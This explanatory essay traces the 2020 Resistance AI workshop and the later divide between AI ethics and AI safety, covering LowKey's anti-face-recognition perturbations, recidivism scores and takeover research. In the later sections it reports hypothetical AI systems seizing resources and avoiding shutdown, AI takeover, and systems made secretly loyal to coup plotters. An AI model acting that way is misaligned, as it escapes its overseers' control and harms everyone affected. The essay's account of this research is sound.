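LowKey helped people avoid surveillance by face recognition. A face recognition system compares a new picture, perhaps from a security camera, with a gallery of photos of known people, often taken from social media or passports. A neural network converts each face into a list of numbers, and the system looks for the gallery photos whose numbers are most similar.

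Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) designed *LowKey* to spoil the gallery. Before someone posts a photo, LowKey changes its pixels in many small steps. Each step pushes the numbers a network computes from the face further from the original ones, while a penalty for visible changes keeps the picture looking much the same to people. Companies don't reveal how their networks work, so LowKey targets four known networks at once, on the assumption that a picture that works against all four will probably work against others. It also includes a blurred copy in the calculation so a company can't undo the changes just by smoothing the image.

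The team tested LowKey with photos of 530 people, applying it to the gallery pictures of 100 of them. Amazon's system ranked the right person first 93.7% of the time without LowKey, but only 0.6% of the time with it. Even among the system's top fifty matches, the right person appeared in only 2.4% of cases with LowKey. Microsoft's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. With an earlier tool, Fawkes, both systems were still right about three times out of four.

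These results assume that every gallery photo of a person has gone through LowKey. But most people have old pictures online, friends who post photos of them, and a passport photo they can't alter. One good unaltered picture could be enough for a match.

The protection has not lasted well either. Once a photo is online, its alterations are fixed, while face recognition keeps improving. Cherepanova and colleagues themselves cautioned that more robust systems might defeat LowKey. Later in 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both LowKey and Fawkes in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They found that a company could train its system to resist the alterations, or wait for better models and run them on the pictures it had already collected.

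Two years later, Agnew and colleagues gave a theoretical account of why people would want such tools anyway. They rated methods in AI ethics by who has to agree before the method works, what knowledge or resources it takes, how fast it is, and how risky it is for the user. Most familiar methods did badly on the first criterion. An audit, for example, can reveal that a system is harming people, but the system's owner still has to agree to fix it. The exceptions were organizing, critique, privacy technology, withholding or corrupting data, and "adversarial attacks", the category that includes LowKey.

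Agnew and colleagues rated adversarial attacks as fast and fairly safe, but noted that most require expert skills. LowKey's web page was an attempt to solve that problem. Agnew and colleagues also pointed out that hiding is often not what people want. A trans person, for example, may want to remove a former name from a dataset and keep using the service.

One objection is that criminals can hide from face recognition too. The paper argues that the ability to resist is still worth having because it would oblige developers to win broad consent. This argument is less persuasive when the person resisting is an abuser trying to avoid identification. LowKey's history also suggests a weakness in the ratings, where regulation scores lower because it depends on other people's cooperation. A company is free to work around a tool that needs no cooperation, because the tool doesn't bind anyone. A law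 against collecting the photos would take longer to arrive but would be harder to get around.

Two of Agnew's co-authors, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, had written a 2020 paper on decolonial AI with Marie-Therese Png, another of the workshop's organizers.

### Doing without scale

In *Against Scale* (2020), Alex Hanna, then at Google, and Tina Park, an independent researcher, criticized "scale thinking", an assumption behind much of the technology industry. A system is scalable if it can grow without anyone rethinking its basic parts, and scale thinking is the belief that scalability is morally good as well as convenient. People who think this way try to measure everything and design systems around a few elements that they can count and adjust.

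According to Hanna and Park, this requires workers and users to be interchangeable, so people who differ from the expected user get poor service. They cite an example from the media scholar Safiya Noble, in which the owner of a hair salon for Black customers in a mostly white college town found that the review site Yelp made her business nearly invisible. Getting listed took a lot of work, and her customers were reluctant to "check in" on the site because they already felt watched.

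Hanna and Park proposed mutual aid as an alternative, in which members of a community meet each other's needs and try to change the conditions that caused them. Bed-Stuy Strong, a group in Brooklyn, distributed food and money during the pandemic. Its volunteer programmers chose to support relationships between neighbours instead of building a system that could expand to other cities. They expected a donor one week to be a recipient the next, and used software to notice differences between people, such as whether they were elderly or had children at home. Hanna and Park suggested that designers ask whether a system centralizes power, whether it treats people as interchangeable, and whether taking part makes people more or less likely to act together.

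The essay explains well why a service for everyone can fail particular people, but it says less about what is lost by staying small. Many neighbourhoods had no Bed-Stuy Strong, and the essay doesn't compare how many people the group helped with how many a larger scheme might have helped. One of its other examples even supports working at a larger scale. The Black Panther Party's free breakfasts, it notes, gave the federal government a model for a national school programme, which could feed far more children than the party could.

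Criticism of scale appeared again in the AI Resist List, an online collection of resistance to the AI industry that launched on 20 May 2026. Its makers, who include the journalist Karen Hao, oppose what they call the "scale at all costs" approach. Hao's announcement, quoted in the blogger spitevillage's *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (2026), said the collection had roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight projects under the heading "Possible Futures".

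*The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) explains how the team compiled its list. A journalist from Syria and another based on the US-Mexico border did the first research. The team contacted every group before publication and, with one exception, included only those that consented. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from outside the wealthy West. In Japan, a union took IBM to a labour commission over the data behind an AI system that helped set wages, and won a favourable settlement. Residents of Quilicura, in Chile, spent twelve hours answering 25,000 questions on a website that looked like a chatbot, to make users think about the water that data centres consume.

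Molnar's own research laboratory supported the list, so her account is an insider's. She did not claim that resistance always succeeds, and chosen examples can't show how often it does. But these entries go well beyond anything in the 2020 programme, because most involve people who confronted a company or a government directly.

There is little evidence that *The AI Resist List* descends from the workshop. The list credits a different model, a list of ways to resist authoritarianism by the group Choose Democracy, and Molnar doesn't mention the workshop. The personal link is through one of the list's backers, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google and where Hanna later became director of research. People from the workshop's circle were therefore still working on similar problems, but this is a weaker connection than the shared authors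 and citations that join the values study to the surveillance study.

The workshop seems never to have met again. Later gatherings had other organizers and a different audience. On the day the AI Resist List came out, DAIR held a one-hour online event that launched the Luddite Lab Resource Hub, a collection of materials for people fighting the use of AI in their workplaces. NCEJN's *Resist AI with The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR)* advertised the event to environmental justice campaigners in North Carolina.

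## Power, alignment and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

Benjamin Laufer's workshop paper, "Abandoning Criminal Risk and Recidivism", was about software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge may consult such a score when deciding whether to jail someone before trial. In the subtitle, Laufer located the danger in the goals of these systems. People who study fairness or alignment also have reasons to object to such scores, but these only partly overlap with the Resistance AI organizers' reasons.

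### One score, three objections

In an invented example, two districts have 1,000 defendants each, and a program labels every defendant high or low risk. Within two years, police rearrest 400 people from District A and 240 from District B. In both districts, they rearrest 60% of those labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 500 | 100 |
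| High-risk label, later rearrested | 300 | 60 |
| Low-risk label | 500 | 900 |
| Low-risk label, later rearrested | 100 | 180 |
| High-risk labels among people never rearrested | 200 of 600 (33%) | 40 of 760 (5%) |

A researcher checking for fairness would notice in the last row that, among people whom police never rearrested, those from District A were more than six times as likely to have a high-risk label. The program's maker could answer that a label means the same thing in both districts, which is also a common standard of fairness. When rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score can't meet that standard and also equalize the rates of false alarms and misses, so someone has to choose between these goals.

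An alignment researcher would object to the use of rearrests, because the court wants to prevent crime but the program can learn only from what police recorded. Suppose 480 people in each district committed another offence, and police caught five in six of them in District A, where they patrol heavily, and half of them in District B. That would produce the 400 and 240 rearrests. People in the two districts offended equally often, so the difference the program learned comes from policing. More data of the same kind would only make the program reproduce that difference more precisely. The fairness check would also miss the problem, because it counts errors against the same arrest records.

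Even actual offences might be the wrong thing to predict. A judge needs to know what difference jail would make, and time in jail can make someone more likely to offend later.

Suppose engineers solve all this, and the score does exactly what the court wants. If alignment means pursuing the goals of designers or users, their work is finished, but the defendant is neither. The court still decides how high a score justifies jail, and the defendant may have no way to inspect or challenge the score. Supporters of the power framing would therefore still object and ask whether the court should have such a score at all. Some safety researchers define alignment more broadly, as agreement with human values. That brings the two views closer, but somebody would still have to decide whose values count when the defendant and the court disagree.

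There is also a case for keeping the risk score. In *Preventive Justice*, the legal scholar Slobogin (2024) argued that risk assessment could in theory put fewer people of every ethnicity in jail before trial, shorten sentences for low-risk offenders and direct treatment to the people who need it. Abolishing the score would leave judges' power over defendants intact, because they would still estimate risk themselves. However, the benefits Slobogin describes depend on officials using the score to release people, and officials could instead use it to justify holding more, so even supporters of the software have reason to care who controls it.

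### A system that nobody controls

Asking who holds power through a system assumes that somebody does, and safety researchers worry about systems for which this might be false. In a guide for researchers new to AI safety, Sam Bowman (2022) explained how a very capable system could become dangerous by accident. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. His toy example is a machine that computes pi to ever more digits. It would eventually need all the Sun's energy, and taking that energy would harm its owner along with everyone else.

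In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) suggested that some AI ethicists overlook the danger of an AI takeover because of their politics. People who see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups may struggle to make sense of a risk that "strikes against all humans equally". He called this speculation, and argued separately that the risk is real because machines can surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, could do so fairly soon, and may have goals unlike ours unless someone makes sure otherwise. He admitted that the timing was very uncertain, but thought it reckless to assume for that reason that the danger was decades away.

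Critics can reply that companies and states choose to fund such a system and could choose not to. Timnit Gebru, who spoke at the workshop, later made a related argument with Émile Torres. They traced the pursuit of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities to a group of futurist movements that, they argued, had roots in eugenics. According to Häggström, who is hostile to their argument, Torres considers superintelligence an inherently Western and colonial project and blames capitalism as well as those movements.

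This reply identifies the people who could prevent the danger, but it doesn't help anyone control the system once it is running. The safety objection is also incomplete, because a disaster may kill everyone equally even though only a few people chose to risk it. The power framing helps explain that choice, and alignment research helps explain what might happen afterwards. Bowman's guide included both. He wrote that unless the world stops developing such systems, people need to align them, get every capable developer to use the alignment methods, and govern the operators so that they act in humanity's interest.

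### Safety at the 2020 conference

The Resistance AI organizers accepted 35 submissions, none of which mentions alignment, AI safety or existential risk in its title. This was not unusual at NeurIPS that year. None of the roughly sixty workshops listed has "safety" or "alignment" in its title, while three have "fair" or "fairness". Titles are only a rough guide, since a workshop on reinforcement learning may well have included safety papers.

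Two workshops came closest. Stuart Russell helped organize one, on broader impacts. The other was Cooperative AI, whose organizers included Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, and Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance. Its organizers wanted researchers to build machines that can negotiate, keep commitments and learn what people prefer. Their examples of cooperation ranged from driving on a highway to disarmament.

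Cooperative AI and Resistance AI both dealt with relations between parties who want different things. The Cooperative AI organizers began with problems in which everyone could end up better off, and looked for ways to reach agreement. The Resistance AI organizers began with parties of very unequal power. A bargain can benefit both sides and still be unfair, as when a worker accepts constant monitoring because the alternative is unemployment. A theory of cooperation can account for such unfairness only if it considers what each side could do without a deal.

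Safety had its own place at the conference soon afterwards. A 2026 literature survey draws on "NeurIPS ML Safety" papers from 2022 to 2024.

### How the two communities grew apart

By 2022, the differences were partly political. Bowman wrote that people around FAccT tended to be openly on the left, oppose big technology companies and value political work, while people in AI safety tended to avoid contentious politics and build coalitions. He thought this was because they worked on different problems. A law in the US or the EU can do a lot about discrimination there, but if one reckless laboratory anywhere could cause a global catastrophe, such a law might mainly slow down the most careful developers.

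This explains why safety researchers wanted broad agreement, but it doesn't make their approach politically neutral. A coalition that includes the leading companies will struggle to demand that they give up power, as the Resistance AI organizers wanted. Bowman, who was on the safety side, warned that his account reflected the people he had met and would soon be out of date. He also noted that the two sides shared some questions and that many technical researchers in the FAccT community worked on alignment problems.

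In November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström quotes the remark and considers it exaggerated but partly true.

The quarrel became more public in 2023, after two open letters warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Critics complained that AI safety was drawing attention away from present harms. Häggström looked for similar complaints from the safety side and found few. He concluded that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says his own sympathies lie mostly with safety, and he did not count the complaints systematically. Safety researchers also had less reason to complain, because they were getting the attention then.

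Häggström cites two early studies on whether AI safety gained at the expense of AI ethics. Grunewald examined several measures of attention and resources after the letters and found that AI ethics gained substantially during the rest of 2023. This doesn't show that the letters helped, because other events that year, including the spread of ChatGPT, may have contributed. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics. Neither study is conclusive, but both count against the idea that attention to AI safety must harm AI ethics.

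Others argued that the division was a false binary. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed the continuities between the two sides, and in December 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that both groups needed to "get on the same side right away". Users had just found ways to make ChatGPT produce racist insults and drug recipes, so its maker could not reliably control it. Alexander argued that people who wanted a less racist system and people who feared extinction both needed that to change.

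Better control would help the developer of a reoffending score remove a bias or correct a badly chosen target, but it would not help a defendant who objects to the court's purpose. Alexander's alliance is therefore easier for people who mainly want AI systems to work as intended than for people who object to the intentions.

Häggström also rejected the usual labels of "near-term" for ethics and "long-term" for safety. In 2020, a prominent forecast put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates were under ten years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" if leading experts expected it within the decade. The "near-term" label also fits the workshop badly, because its participants discussed colonialism and the lasting effects of racism, which are long-term problems.

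He preferred to see ethics and safety as allies against accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI without much regulation. Torres grouped safety researchers with the accelerationists because of their shared intellectual history, and expected safety researchers to join the race once they thought alignment was solved. Häggström found this unfair but admitted there was some evidence for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all endorsed a warning about extinction while competing to build more powerful systems. A researcher who judges people by how they use their power would give the competition more weight than the warning.

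### Comparing 3,550 papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of the two fields. It uses only the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers come from two conferences, FAccT and AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society). AI safety had no comparable conference, so the safety papers come from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and other organizations, and individual researchers.

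A language model converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The pair then measured how similar the lists were for papers from the same year, and found that the two fields grew more similar over time. To see which field was moving, they compared each paper with the average paper from the other field. Safety papers were moving towards ethics more than ethics papers were moving towards safety.

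The two fields' abstracts may have become more alike because safety researchers have taken up social questions. Both fields may also have started writing about the same chatbots, which would make their abstracts more similar even if they disagreed about everything else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that researchers may now be using AI tools that make their prose more uniform. The measure reflects papers' topics better than their authors' aims, so it can't show that the political differences have shrunk.

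One of the two authors also read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three types of risk and remedy. Both fields studied misleading benchmarks, weak governance and systems that nobody can interpret, often for different reasons. Ethics researchers wanted explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to help prevent the failure. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their studies, but safety researchers almost never did. This last difference matters most for the power framing because one of the workshop's main proposals was to involve the people a system targets.

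The choice of papers limits these findings. FAccT and AIES are the largest ethics conferences, but the collection omits workshop proposals and work from law, philosophy and other venues. The safety collection leaves out blog posts, including those on LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out funding and lobbying, which they thought might be the main causes of the fiercest conflict.

They describe four ways in which the two sides deal with their differences:

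- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** people refuse to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** the two groups share venues but pursue separate agendas.
- **Critical bridging:** they work on common problems while being explicit about where they disagree.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not classify the Resistance AI Workshop. Coexistence seems the best fit, though this is an interpretation. The organizers were confrontational towards companies, governments and AI research in general, but their statement and the accepted titles contain no attacks on AI safety. They met at the same conference as Cooperative AI, and neither group's description mentions the other. Disengagement fits less well, because the organizers rejected neutrality and there is no sign that they deliberately avoided the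 subject of AI safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging and recommend starting with shared problems. They concede that this may undervalue confrontation where compromise would lead to ethics-washing or its safety equivalent. The Resistance AI organizers had the same worry about "AI for good". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ask whether researchers could treat today's biased systems and a future loss of control as points on one scale, running from small to large imbalances of power. The reoffending score would be near one end and Bowman's pi machine near the other. The idea is attractive, but it would need a way to measure power.

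### Power concentration as a safety problem

In 2025 and 2026, some safety researchers gave more attention to people using AI to seize power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "AI-assisted coups" among the risks that the safety literature covers, in the same category as biochemical weapons. In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that people who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems do those jobs, a small group may no longer need anyone's consent. Such a group might command the systems openly, make them secretly loyal to it, or have access to much better AI than everyone else.

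Here, successful alignment can make things worse, because a coup leader needs a system that faithfully does what its operator intends. The objection to the reoffending score is similar. That system also works properly, and the problem is what its owner can do to other people.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, also from 2025, described a slower process. It argued that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and ordinary people lose influence even if no system rebels and nobody plans a takeover. Eventually, even owners and politicians might be unable to change course. Some people can be identified as gaining power in the early stages, but by the end there might be nobody who is. The safety side had accused the power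 framing of missing this case.

These researchers share the workshop's concern with power, but they mostly fear losing existing protections, such as elections, courts and the ability of ordinary people to refuse. The Resistance AI organizers thought that those institutions had never given many people much protection. A central example of what they opposed was a court lawfully using a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which involves no coup. The two concerns therefore call for different remedies. Someone worried about coups might check AI systems for hidden loyalties and make sure that no single group controls the best ones. This could prevent a dictatorship without changing how the court treats the defendant.

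### Participants who crossed the divide

A few people from the workshop later worked on AI safety or topics it covers. Alan Chan, who wrote the workshop paper on the role of graduate students, went on to complete a doctorate at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. GovAI's page on him, *Alan Chan*, lists him as a senior research fellow who studies how to govern AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. The publications featured there are about automating AI research and about agents flooding government services with requests.

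In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, Chan wrote that a misaligned being that was more intelligent than people would probably outcompete them, and that conflict between aligned systems could still be catastrophic. The second point is a safety argument, but it shares the workshop's premise that making each system do what its owner wants is not enough.

Micah Carroll moved closer to the companies that the workshop criticized. NeurIPS's list of workshops includes him as a fifteenth organizer, while other sources list only the other fourteen. According to his profile at MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, he is on OpenAI's safety team, on leave from a doctorate at Berkeley. His research at Berkeley was about aligning AI with people whose preferences change, including when the AI causes the change. For example, a recommendation system might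 learn to make its users more predictable because that makes them easier to satisfy. This is an alignment problem because it is unclear which preferences the system should satisfy, and a problem of power because the company's product is changing what people want.

By contrast, Sayash Kapoor, another organizer, challenges the idea of AI as an existential threat in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay he wrote with Arvind Narayanan. According to his home page, he also co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* with Narayanan, won a best paper award at FAccT and will join Berkeley's School of Information in autumn 2027. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists the essay and a February 2026 paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose a new way to evaluate the reliability of AI agents. Safety researchers also need to know how reliable agents are, whether or not they share his view of existential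 risk.
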